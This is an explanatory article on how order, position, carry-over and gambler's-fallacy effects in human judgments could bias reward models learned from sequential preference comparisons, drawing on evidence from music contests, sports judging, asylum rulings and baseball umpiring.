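# Order and anchoring effects in sequential human feedback for reward learning

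## How a reward is learned from human comparisons, and where order enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot body) tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. An engineer has to write the rule that determines the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. A good backflip or a helpful answer, for example, is hard to define in code, though most people recognise one when they see it. RLHF replaces the hand-written rule with a reward model, which is a function that scores behaviour and is fitted to human judgments.

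People mostly give those judgments one after another, and the order may matter. An order effect is any change in a judgment caused by when, or in what order, a person sees the same items. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences as an open question, and points out that current practice treats answers given in sequence as if they were independent.

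### The training loop

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning from people's reactions back to early systems such as TAMER, in which a person rewarded the agent directly, and follows it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The modern form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind.

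Their system runs three processes in parallel. The agent acts according to its current policy, the rule by which it picks actions, producing trajectories, or recorded stretches of behaviour. Software cuts clips of one to two seconds from these and shows them to a person in pairs. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the software discards the pair. Meanwhile, a supervised learning program fits the reward model to all the answers collected so far, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to score well on that model. The updated policy then produces new trajectories, from which the software cuts new clips for the person to compare.

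The method needs little human input. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of their time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, gathered in under an hour. Human feedback covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. Any quirk in a few hundred answers can therefore affect a very large amount of behaviour.

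People also have to keep answering questions while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, the results were sometimes bizarre. An agent playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. But when the questions are spread over training, the first clips a person sees come from an untrained policy and the last ones from a competent policy, so a clip's position in the series is correlated with its quality.

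### From answers to values

To turn "this one is better" into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their values. If v(A) and v(B) are the values of clips A and B, then

P(A beats B) = exp(v(A)) / [exp(v(A)) + exp(v(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B)))].

The value of a clip is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for its steps. Two clips of equal value each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If their values differ by 1, the higher-valued clip has a 73 per cent chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88 per cent chance. Adding the same constant to every clip's value leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the two values.

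Fitting means choosing the values that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. In practice the program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one query is

loss = −[m(A) log P(A beats B) + m(B) log P(B beats A)],

where m(A) is 1 and m(B) is 0 if the person chose A, and both are one half for a tie. Suppose the model currently puts A ahead by 1. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chooses B, it is 1.31, and the next adjustment pulls the two values closer together. The program adds up this loss over the whole database of answers.

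The formula's only inputs are the values of the two clips. If a person chose A partly because A came second, or because the clip before it was dreadful, the fitting process can only account for that by raising A's estimated value.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which is a reason to ask for comparisons even though a score would carry more information. They also tested both kinds of feedback with labels computed from the true reward, which removes human inconsistency. On simulated robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was reliably better.

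### How preference data are gathered now

Most preference data today concern text. A person reads two answers from a language model and picks the better one, often on a five- or eight-point scale that developers then reduce to a win or loss. According to Lambert, long conversations usually continue from the answer the person chose. Developers tend to buy these judgments from specialist vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches. In 2026, each judgment cost about a dollar or more, and the cost per prompt sometimes exceeded ten dollars. A judgment from another AI model costs less than a cent, so AI models supply much of the feedback, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

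*Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that some large companies employ full-time annotators, and examines the cheaper alternative of asking ordinary users to choose between two responses. The French state runs a public comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), where people vote without knowing which models they are judging. The site had gathered 250,000 votes by February 2026. Many chat products also let users rate each answer on its own with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

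### Four ways to put the questions

A designer has to decide which items to show the person, and when. The table shows three questions for each of four designs, with the clips arriving in alphabetical order.

| Design | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Clips used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | A or B? | C or D? | E or F? | 6 |
| King of the hill | A or B? (B wins and stays) | B or C? (B wins and stays) | B or D? (D wins and stays) | 4 |
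| Newest against previous | A or B? | B or C? | C or D? | 4 |
| Single items rated on arrival | Score A | Score B | Score C | 3 |

In the standard design, a person compares independent pairs of items drawn at random, and the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to the answers. In a king-of-the-hill query, the person compares each new item (the challenger) with the best so far (the incumbent), and the winner becomes the incumbent for the next query. In the two kinds of streaming query, the person judges each item as it arrives, either against the item just before it or alone.

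Sequential designs are attractive because they need fewer trajectories. In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which presents the SeqRank method, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out that N answers about independent pairs take 2N trajectories, while N answers in either of the chained designs take N + 1. At each step after the first, the person watches one new clip instead of two.

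Chained answers also let the software infer comparisons that the person never made. In the king-of-the-hill row, the person preferred B to A, B to C and D to B. If preferences are transitive (whoever prefers D to B and B to A also prefers D to A), the software can add D over A and D over C, so three answers produce five labelled pairs. With the same four clips, comparing each new clip with the previous one gives B over A, B over C and D over C, which imply nothing further. If each clip had been better than the last, either design would have produced all six possible pairs. But if the person picked D over B only because D was new, the two inferred labels rest on the same mistake.

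*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a design that inserts each new clip into a ranked list, which takes several questions per clip. Each answer yields more pairs as the list grows, but a fixed number of answers then covers fewer different clips.

Random pairing wastes comparisons when only a few can be collected. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated the ranking of 100 items and found that random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake an adaptive tournament that used fewer than 2,500. Their simulated judges answered only from the gap in value between the two items and had no memory of earlier questions. This is a reasonable way to measure statistical efficiency, but it leaves out any errors that a human judge's memory might introduce.

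### Where order can enter

Order can enter first through a clip's position in the whole series. The same clip may be judged differently as number 3 than as number 300. This is a serial position effect, called primacy if it favours the first item and recency if it favours the last. One possible cause is calibration, in which a judge works out how to map what they see onto the available scores. Single ratings seem the most exposed to serial position effects. A judge who grows more generous during the afternoon raises every late score, but in an independent pair the generosity largely cancels because the judge sees both clips at about the same time.

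Position within a pair is a separate matter. One clip is on the left, or plays first, and people may lean towards that place. Statisticians have had a formula for this since 1977, when Davidson and Beaver added a term to the Bradley–Terry model. In the notation of Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, the log-odds that A wins become

v(A) − v(B) + (α/2)x,

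where x is +1 if A has the favoured place and −1 if B has it, and α measures the size of the advantage. Glickman's example is chess, where White moves first. With α/2 at 0.4, the favoured one of two equal items wins 60 per cent of the time. Ready-made software can estimate such a term, including the package described in *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021). The standard RLHF loss leaves it out.

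Carry-over from the previous item may also pull the next judgment towards that item's value (assimilation) or push it away (contrast). The term comes from medical trials in which each patient receives several treatments in turn. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, part of an online statistics course, advises considering only the treatment immediately before, because if its effect is negligible, those of earlier ones usually are too. A companion page, Penn State's *Disadvantages*, explains that carry-over causes problems when it differs between treatments, and the same applies to reward learning. If every clip had the same effect on the judgment of the next, it would raise all the clips' values equally and cancel out in the comparison. Carry-over distorts the result when a brilliant clip affects the next judgment differently from a poor one. Doctors can leave a gap between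 treatments for the first drug to wash out, but an annotator who answers every few seconds has no such gap.

Order can also enter through the role an item plays. An incumbent has already won at least one comparison, so the judge has seen it before and must change their mind to reject it. Choice inertia is the tendency to keep the current favourite regardless of the new item's quality. A fixed reference can also affect judgments through anchoring, in which a judgment shifts towards a value or item considered beforehand. Role and position are easy to confuse. If the screen always shows the incumbent on the left, no analysis can separate a preference for incumbents from a preference for the left.

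All four effects arise in the person making the comparisons, but the arithmetic can add an order dependence of its own. Some designs borrow the Elo rating system from chess, which updates ratings as results come in. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos note that an item's final rating depends on the order in which it was compared with the others. This would happen even if the judges made no errors. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the complete set of answers avoids the problem, because the fit depends on a sum over the answers, which is the same in any order.

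### Why more answers cure one kind of error only

Suppose a person loses concentration on one query in ten and clicks at random. A clip that should win 73 per cent of its comparisons then wins about 71 per cent. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 1 to roughly 0.89, but the better clip stays ahead, and further answers make the estimate more precise. Christiano and colleagues included a 10 per cent chance of a random answer in their reward model because, they argued, people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the difference is large. When the model accounts for these mistakes, the fit can recover the full gap.

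Unlike random error, a bias towards one position does not average out if the same clip always appears there. Suppose clips A and B are equally good, A is always on the left, and people choose the left clip 60 per cent of the time. A hundred answers would put A's winning rate at 60 per cent, give or take 5 points, and ten thousand would narrow that margin to half a point. The fitted reward for A would be about 0.4 higher than for B, and more answers would only make this false difference seem more certain. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They argue that pooling many answers recovers the signal when disagreement is mostly random error, but that a reward model should not learn variation that tracks presentation order.

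The bias in this example can be removed by showing A on the left half the time. A then wins 60 per cent of the comparisons when it is on the left and 40 per cent when it is on the right, which averages to the correct 50 per cent. This is called counterbalancing, which means showing the same items in opposite orders or roles so that an order effect cancels or can be measured. Assigning sides at random also cancels the effect on average. A systematic bias is therefore harmful to the extent that it consistently favours or penalises particular items, and in sequential designs it does so by construction.

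Order bias can accumulate when each new clip is compared with the one before it. Suppose many judges see eleven equally good clips in the same sequence and favour the newer clip in each pair by 0.4 log-odds. A Bradley–Terry model with a separate value for every clip would add 0.4 at each step, placing the eleventh clip 4 log-odds above the first and predicting that it wins 98 per cent of comparisons between the two. A neural reward model is less affected because it scores what is visible in a clip and keeps no separate value for each one. The bias therefore affects the learned reward only where newer clips look different from older ones, which they usually do during training because the policy that produces them keeps changing.

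In king of the hill, a designer can shuffle which clip appears on the left but not which is the incumbent, because the incumbent is the clip that won the previous query. If judges lean towards incumbents by the same 0.4, a challenger has to be better by 0.4 to have an even chance of winning. A challenger that falls short of that will lose more often than not, and the incumbent will then be compared with the next clip.

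## Music and song contests and the order of performance

The 0.4 bias in these examples is invented. Contests are a good place to measure real order effects because the organisers often draw the order of performance by lot, and jurors mark one performer after another, much as a person rates single clips as they arrive.

### The Queen Elisabeth Competition

The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels is a prestigious classical music contest. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (Flôres and Ginsburgh, 1996) reports that a session attracts about 40 violinists or 85 pianists. Twelve reach the final, and two play on each of six evenings. Each finalist performs a concerto of their choice and a compulsory new work, both with the same orchestra. The finalists have a week to study the new work without outside help, and it premieres on the opening evening, according to the Queen Elisabeth Competition's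 *Imposed works*.

Under the rules that the Queen Elisabeth Competition (2016) issued for its 2017 cello session, candidates draw lots for their place in the order of performance, and they keep that place for all three public rounds. A ministerial official oversees the draw and records the result.

A jury of about 15 people hears the finalists. The organisers keep individual marks secret, so researchers can analyse only the combined ranking. *Serial Position Effect in Group Decision-Making* (Bindas, Kontek and colleagues, 2025) notes that the competition has used a correction that pulls unusually high or low marks towards the contestant's average. This limits the influence of an eccentric juror, but it can't remove a bias that most of the jury shares.

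Flôres and Ginsburgh found that a finalist's rank depended on the day of the performance, especially in piano sessions. Those who appeared first were less likely to finish near the top, and those who played on the fifth day were more likely to. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, examined all the piano and violin sessions from 1956 to 1999 and found that musicians did better if they played later in the week, and later on a given day. Kim and Park (2024), in *Order Bias in Sequential Presentation*, found that finalists on the closing night ranked about one place higher than those on the opening night. One place is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, since the ranks one to twelve have a standard deviation of about 3.5. An effect of this size could easily decide the order of two neighbours in the ranking, but it would rarely turn a weak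 finalist into a winner.

Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, put this effect to use. They wanted to know whether a high rank helps a pianist's career or merely goes to pianists who would have succeeded anyway. Across eleven consecutive competitions, the draw had given some pianists a better rank than others of equal ability. If the lucky ones went on to have better careers, the rank itself must have helped, and Ginsburgh and van Ours concluded that it did. (Their paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2003.)

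### What the draw establishes

Because the order is drawn by lot, a strong pianist is as likely to play on Monday as on Saturday, and over many sessions the players in each slot should be equally good on average. If players in later slots still rank better, something about the slot must be responsible. Without a draw, the organisers could have produced the same pattern by saving their favourites for the end.

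Asakawa, Nakamuro and Yamaguchi (2026) point out in *Does Order Distort Evaluation* that the three Brussels studies used samples of only about 140 performers and did not thoroughly check whether performance order was unrelated to ability. With two players a day over eleven or twelve sessions, each day's average is based on about 24 performances, so the apparent advantage of the fifth day over the sixth may be chance.

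The earlier rounds may also cause the final to understate the handicap of playing early. If candidates kept the same place in every round, as in the 2017 rules, and early places were a handicap from the start, then the early players who reached the final had to be unusually good.

A draw also cannot separate the jury's behaviour from everything else that changes during the week. One explanation is that the jurors get to know the compulsory piece. On Monday they hear a difficult new work for the first time, and they may blame the pianist for what they don't follow in the music. By Saturday they have heard it ten times. Kim and Park call this the "curse of pioneering" and add that the orchestra also improves.

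This could account for both the gain over the week and the gain within an evening, since the jury has always heard the piece one more time when the second player performs it. But Glejser and Heyndels also found that finalists ranked lower when they chose a popular concerto and higher when they chose a more recent one. If jurors simply rewarded music they knew, the opposite should happen. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because jurors may also compare a famous concerto with famous recordings. Contests where everyone performs something different are a better test, because familiarity with a shared piece can't produce an order effect there.

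### Eurovision, figure skating and New Wave

Every country enters its own song in the Eurovision Song Contest. In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) found that later entries there received higher ratings, with a roughly linear rise across the running order. The rise also appeared in the World and European figure skating championships, where judges score each skater immediately.

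Bruine de Bruin's 2006 follow-up used more skating data, with 7 to 14 judges per competition, and confirmed the advantage of skating later. The estimated gain was 0.02 per position on a percentile-rank scale. Kim and Park simulated the same judging process with a five-point grade and got a gain of about 0.0017 points per position, or 0.04 points between the first and the 24th skater. If their conversion is right, the advantage exists but is very small.

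*Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) analyzes the Eurovision finals of 2009 to 2012. The data end in 2012 because producers began choosing the running order the next year to make a better show. Each final had 25 or 26 songs in random order. National juries of five ranked all the songs, while television viewers voted after the last one. Each later slot was associated with a gain of about 0.14 places in the jury ranking and 0.2 places in the viewers' ranking, or about three and five places between the first and last of 25 songs. The evidence is thin, because the jury result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance even on a one-tailed test, and the difference between juries and viewers could easily be due to chance.

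Antipov and Pokryshevskaya found a clearer effect at New Wave, an international contest for young pop singers. The order is drawn by lot, and 10 to 15 expert judges hold up a card with their score after each song. The data cover 576 performances from 2005 to 2016, or about 16 on each contest day. Singing one slot later improved a singer's placing by about 0.19 places, or nearly three places between the first and last of 16. The effect was suspiciously strong in 2013 but remained when they excluded that year. It also remained when they excluded the opening singers, so it was more than a penalty for going first. Still, order accounted for under 4 per cent of the variation in rank.

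Some of this may come from the singers. Those who perform later can watch their rivals first, and Antipov and Pokryshevskaya acknowledge that this might spur them to sing better.

### Scoring after each performance or at the end

Jurors who give their marks at the end have to remember every performance. When people recall a list, they usually remember the first and last items best. If jurors' marks depended on how well they remembered each performance, we would expect acts in the middle of the programme to do worse, and scoring each act immediately should remove this disadvantage.

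Eurovision jurors have scored each act right after its performance in some years and all acts at the end in others, which allowed Bruine de Bruin to compare the two procedures. Ratings rose with position in much the same way under each, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause. Bruine de Bruin suggests that jurors form an impression of each act as they hear it, regardless of when they record a mark. The procedures were not assigned at random, but results from New Wave also suggest that forgetting is not the main cause, since its judges score immediately and the gain per slot is similar to Eurovision's.

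Memory may still matter in another way, because jurors must remember earlier acts to compare them with the current one. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya describe one such explanation, drawing on the psychologist Amos Tversky's work on comparison. A juror focuses on the current act and looks for features the earlier ones lacked. Among skilled performers these features are mostly strengths, so the later act benefits, but among poor performers they would mostly be faults, so the later act should lose.

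Contests never show the same performances in two orders, but Bindas and colleagues did this with pictures. In three experiments, with 19, 19 and 11 students, each person saw eight landscapes for 30 seconds each and scored them at the end. After 40 minutes or five weeks, they scored the same pictures in a different order. Bindas and colleagues report that order influenced the group's ranking, though not consistently across six methods of combining the scores. No group saw the same order twice, so an order effect is hard to distinguish from people changing their minds.

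### When only the start of the series matters

Other contests show no steady rise. Asakawa and colleagues studied the solo preliminaries of Japan's largest piano competition from 2004 to 2022, using about 1.85 million observations. A computer sets the order, and the players learn it on the day. Five judges mark each player after the performance, though they can revise earlier marks. The first player scored 0.117 standard deviations below those who played eleventh or later. The penalty was 0.077 for the second player and 0.063 for the third, and it had almost disappeared by the tenth. Playing last brought no advantage. In the most advanced classes, the first player's penalty was about three times as large.

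In *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025) found that the judges of the technical challenge on *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish they tasted and gave no advantage to the last. In this challenge, all the contestants bake the same dish and put it at a randomly assigned place on a table. The judges taste the dishes in order, without knowing who made them, and then rank them all.

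The blog post *Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* (sex-drugs-economics, 2025) quotes figures showing that, in an episode with ten dishes, being first improved a baker's ranking by about one place and raised the chance of finishing in the top half by 14 to 15 percentage points. Beyond the first dish, order made no difference. The same bias appeared in versions of the show from other English-speaking countries. This is unusually good evidence about judges because the bakers finish their work before the tasting starts, so nerves and extra motivation can't explain the result. However, some dishes might cool or melt while they wait.

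Real Arai and Ryosuke Okazawa found that acts in a Japanese television comedy contest benefited from performing first. Ten acts drew numbered balls from a box to decide their order. After each act, 100 amateur judges voted on whether it deserved to be broadcast. They could approve as many acts as they liked, and the five with the most votes went on air. According to the post on sex-drugs-economics, the opening act's vote share was about 9.3 per cent higher than that of the middle acts, and the closing act's was 3.1 per cent higher. Going first raised the chance of reaching the top five by about 20 per cent.

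*Is it advantageous to be first* (2025), Osaka Metropolitan University's summary of the research, suggests that judges tend to give the first act a default verdict, which helps when many acts can win. This is a form of calibration, and it could also explain why the first pianist loses in a stricter contest.

### Small effects and null results

The null result in the title of Rotthoff's 2015 study, *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, concerns only the influence of the gymnast immediately before. Rotthoff did find higher scores for later gymnasts overall, as Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021) explain in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*. The data came from the qualifying round of the 2009 World Championships, where coaches could choose the order of their athletes, so coaches who kept their best gymnast for last could have produced that pattern. A second Rotthoff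 study, in 2020, found no consistent overall effect.

Joustra and colleagues instead used finals, in which eight gymnasts perform in an order drawn by lot. They collected 1,434 routines from 18 major tournaments between 2009 and 2017. Five judges deduct points for faults in execution, and the gymnast's mark is the average of their scores without the highest and lowest. Women's marks rose by 0.044 standard deviations with each later position, or about 0.3 from first to last. Men's marks rose by 0.006 per position, which is indistinguishable from zero.

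Joustra and colleagues suggest that judges have more room for bias in women's events, where they also assess artistry. But the estimates for men and women differ by only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, which is not firm evidence of a real difference.

The most convincing null result comes from university interviews in Seoul. Kim and Park analysed about 8,000 interviews, held in random order in groups of 8 to 31 candidates. Two trained interviewers graded each candidate separately on a five-point scale, after discussing model answers to the questions set in advance. In the track with the larger groups, the predicted grade changed by at most 0.07 points, or 0.06 standard deviations, between the first and the 31st candidate. Kim and Park conclude that order had no practical importance. However, they also estimate that the last candidate in a group in that track gained about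 0.2 standard deviations on two of the abilities graded. The other track showed no such gain.

| Contest | Items in a series | How judges decide | Random order? | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elisabeth final | 12 | Marks combined into a ranking | Yes | Later players gain |
| Eurovision, 2009–2012 | 25–26 | Juries rank all songs; viewers vote at the end | Yes | Later songs gain, on weak evidence |
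| New Wave | About 16 | Score after each song | Yes | Later singers gain |
| Japanese piano preliminaries | Varies | Score after each player; revision allowed | Yes | First few players lose |
| *Bake Off* | About 10 | Rank all dishes after tasting | Yes | First dish gains |
| Japanese comedy | 10 | Approve or not after each act | Yes | First act gains, last gains slightly |
| Gymnastics finals | 8 | Deductions for each routine | Yes | Later women gain; no clear effect for men |
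| Seoul interviews | 8–31 | Two separate grades per candidate | Yes | Very little |

The timing of the scores does not explain why the results differ. New Wave and the comedy contest both use immediate scoring, yet one favours late performers and the other favours the first. Eurovision and *Bake Off* are both scored at the end, and their results differ in the same way.

### A song contest where the winner stays

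The South Korean programme *Immortal Songs 2* runs a king-of-the-hill contest between singers, who appear in random order. *How people vote in contests* (2021) reports that the challenger's chance of winning was 50 per cent in every round.

A constant 50 per cent win rate for challengers is surprisingly high. If the votes tracked quality perfectly, a challenger in the second round would have to be the best of three singers to win, which happens one time in three. In the third round it would be one time in four. The constant rate suggests that audiences favour the newcomer, the opposite of choice inertia. The votes may instead have little to do with quality, since coin tosses would also give 50 per cent. The challenger has also just sung, while the incumbent's performance is further back in memory. Someone who can replay both clips before answering would not face that imbalance.

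### From juries to paid raters

The contests give little reason to think that expertise or immediate scoring will protect a rater from order effects. Other parts of the evidence transfer less well, because performers can get nervous, watch their rivals or benefit from a better-rehearsed orchestra. Any share of the effect that comes from the performers should disappear when raters judge recorded clips. *Bake Off* suggests that some of the effect would remain, and so does *ManzaiSet*. In that study, Kawamura, Nakai and Rekimoto (2025) filmed 241 people watching up to ten recorded performances of manzai, a Japanese style of comedy, in random order. They found a positive effect of viewing order, though their participants were watching comedy and did not have to pick a winner.

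The direction of the bias is harder to predict. Contest finalists are nearly all good, whereas the first clips from an untrained agent are nearly all bad. If judges focus on what is distinctive about the latest item, appearing later could raise a contestant's score but lower a clip's rating early in training.

The jurors in Brussels all hear the same players in the same order, but a company with a fixed set of clips can give each paid rater a different order, so that the effect of order averages out. This is only partly possible when the clips come from an agent that is still learning, because the later clips do not exist when the earlier ones are rated.

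The length of the series matters too. A penalty on the first three items affects 15 per cent of a contest with 20 performers, but only 0.6 per cent of a session with 500 clips. If raters have to re-establish their standards after every break, though, splitting those clips into ten sessions of 50 would raise the share to 6 per cent.

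## Gymnastics and diving, where the previous performance shifts the next score

A score may also depend on who performed immediately before. This carry-over can happen anywhere in a series, even hours after a rater has settled into a steady standard. A performer benefits from following a strong performance if scores shift towards the previous score (assimilation), and from following a weak one if they shift away from it (contrast).

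### Gymnasts at the Athens Olympics

Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, analysed gymnastics scores from the 2004 Athens Olympics and found assimilation, meaning that gymnasts tended to score higher after a gymnast who had scored well and lower after one who had scored badly.

Perfect judges would produce the same pattern if neighbouring gymnasts were similar in ability. Joustra and colleagues point out, as Damisch and colleagues had acknowledged, that the starting order in the Athens data was not random, so good gymnasts may mostly have followed other good ones. The Athens scores alone therefore can't show how much of the correlation came from the judges.

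Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which performances people see. Damisch and colleagues showed students and experienced judges a single pair of performances. In one experiment, a preliminary task led participants to look for either similarities or differences. In another, they varied the athletes' apparent nationalities, so that the two seemed to come from the same country or from different ones. The second score moved towards the first when the athletes seemed similar and away from it when they seemed different. This is better evidence about cause than the Olympic scores, but judging one pair is very different from judging performances all afternoon.

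Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, ran the same kind of test with exams. Participants played a teacher grading two students, using written transcripts in one experiment and audio recordings in two others. The first student did either well or badly, and a seemingly unrelated task again primed participants to look for similarities or differences. Both assimilation and contrast appeared, but assimilation was stronger across the three experiments. Mussweiler and Plessner were examiners of this doctoral thesis, so it is not fully independent support for their account.

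### How one comparison can pull either way

Mussweiler's *'Everything is relative'* explains both directions of the shift by the evidence a judge looks for. The judge compares the new performance with the previous one and forms a rough first impression that the two are similar or different. The judge then searches for evidence that fits this impression, and that evidence is foremost in mind when the judge gives a score.

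Suppose a gymnast with good height and a slight wobble on landing follows a brilliant one. A judge looking for similarities between the two notices the height and scores generously, while a judge looking for differences notices the wobble and scores harshly. On this account, people usually look for similarities first, perhaps because that is quicker, which would make assimilation the default.

Haar tested the search step more directly with a simulated oral exam in which participants chose the questions. They asked harder questions when they expected a student to do well. This tendency was strongest at the start and weakened as the answers came in, which suggests that people correct a mistaken expectation if they get enough evidence. A rater watching a clip of one or two seconds has little chance to do that.

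To see how much the direction matters, suppose a judge shifts each score by a fraction k of the gap between the current performance and the previous one:

score = v + k(p − v),

where v is the score the current performance deserves and p is the score the previous one deserved. With k at 0.1 the judge assimilates, and with k at −0.1 the judge contrasts. A routine that deserves 6 out of 10 then gets these scores:

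| Previous performance | Score under assimilation | Score under contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (8) | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Weak (4) | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The same routine's score differs by 0.4 points depending on which routine came before it. If one of two equally good clips follows a strong clip and the other follows a weak one, a reward model fitted to their scores would learn a false gap of 0.4 points between them. The sign of k determines which clip the model scores higher.

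### Contrast in synchronised diving

Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, examined 3,872 scores from the eight synchronised diving finals at the 2012 and 2016 Olympics. Each final has eight pairs of divers, who dive five times in women's events and six times in men's. A computer sets the diving order at random. Eleven judges score each dive from 0 to 10 immediately, without consulting one another. Kramer correlated each score with the one the same judge gave the previous dive.

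Across whole finals these correlations were positive, between 0.04 and 0.29, which looks like assimilation. But divers attempt harder dives in the later rounds and make more mistakes on them. High scores therefore sit next to other high scores early in a final, and low scores next to low ones at the end, whatever the judges do. (This also explains why diving scores fall over a final, when many contests favour late performers.)

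Kramer then compared dives only within the same round, and the correlation changed sign. It was between −0.19 and −0.36 in six of the finals and about zero in the other two, the women's events of 2016. Most of these results changed little after adjusting for the difficulty of each dive. Kramer concluded that the judges were contrasting each dive with the one before.

Some of this negative correlation would appear even with perfect judges. If one dive scores above its round's average, the other seven must average below it, so a good dive tends to have a poorer neighbour. For eight scores in random order, the expected correlation between neighbours is about −1/7, or −0.14. Kramer's eight finals average −0.21, so the short rounds may account for around two thirds of the apparent contrast.

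The draw also happens only once per final. A pair drawn to dive after the favourites dives after them in every round, and all eleven judges watch the same dives. The 3,872 scores therefore come from only eight random orders. If strong and weak pairs happened to alternate in one of them, that pattern would recur in every round and in every judge's scores. Kramer's confidence intervals treat the judges and rounds as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

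### Could both results be right?

If the direction of the effect depends on what judges look for, scores could shift toward the previous score in gymnastics (assimilation) and away from it in diving (contrast). Kramer suggests that judges of synchronised diving look for discrepancies between partners throughout the event, and that this gets them into the habit of noticing differences between successive pairs.

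Kramer had predicted assimilation, which seemed reasonable because the divers in a final are of the same sex and similar age, wear similar clothes and perform many of the same dives. An account is hard to test if it can also explain the opposite of what it predicted. But Kramer's explanation, that looking for discrepancies causes contrast, can be tested. Only five of the eleven judges score synchronisation, while the other six each watch a single diver's technique. If the explanation is right, contrast should be stronger among the five, but Kramer's analysis pooled all eleven.

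Viewing time doesn't explain the difference between the two results either. Experiments on perception tend to find assimilation when people see something for a fraction of a second and contrast when they see it for longer. A gymnastics routine usually lasts much longer than a dive, so this pattern would predict contrast in gymnastics and assimilation in diving, the reverse of what the two studies found.

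Both effects may also be small among elite judges. In the randomised gymnastics finals that Joustra and colleagues studied, a one-standard-deviation increase in the previous routine's score changed the next gymnast's score by −0.013 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. This is a better test than either the Athens or the diving data because it uses 180 separate draws. The result makes an average shift as large as the one in the worked example unlikely in either direction. However, gymnastics changed its scoring system after Athens, and a separate panel now marks execution. The average could also be near zero because assimilation between some gymnasts offsets contrast between others.

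Studies of essay marking have also found both contrast and assimilation. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes early experiments that found contrast, with college students giving the same mediocre essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. The paper's own analysis found assimilation. The raters in the early experiments were mostly untrained and marked only a few essays, so training or the length of the series might explain the difference, but we can't tell which by comparing separate studies.

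### The expectation that a run must end

Because of the gambler's fallacy, many people expect tails after a coin lands heads five times in a row, although the chance is still one half. Someone who has just approved two applications may likewise expect the next to be weak and lean towards refusing it before reading it.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this pattern in yes-or-no decisions that people make as part of their jobs, starting with US asylum rulings. Immigration courts assign cases to judges at random, and the judges mostly hear them in order of arrival. Across 150,357 decisions by 357 judges, a judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case.

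The effect is larger than average in some groups. Chen and colleagues excluded judges who nearly always decided one way for a given type of applicant. They kept only consecutive cases that a judge heard on the same day and that had begun in the same way, either with a voluntary application or after the authorities had detained the person. The effect then rose to 3.3 percentage points, enough to change the outcome of about 1.6 per cent of those cases. After two grants in a row, judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum than after two refusals, a considerable difference for an applicant given the overall grant rate of 29 per cent.

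Their second case came from an experiment in India, in which bank loan officers each reviewed six real loan files in random order. Some officers earned the same amount for every loan they approved, whether or not the borrower had repaid it. These officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. Among officers who neither approved nor rejected nearly everything, the difference was 23 points under this scheme and 5 points when pay depended on accuracy.

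Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who noticed this would have been right to expect some alternation. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because the experimenters had said that the files came at random from a large pool, and because officers with more to gain from accuracy alternated less.

Baseball provides the largest sample, with about 1.5 million pitches. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike if it crossed a defined zone and a ball if it missed. Chen and colleagues used tracking data to compare calls on pitches in the same place. Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for borderline pitches than for obvious ones, which would be expected if umpires rely more on expectations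 when they can't see clearly.

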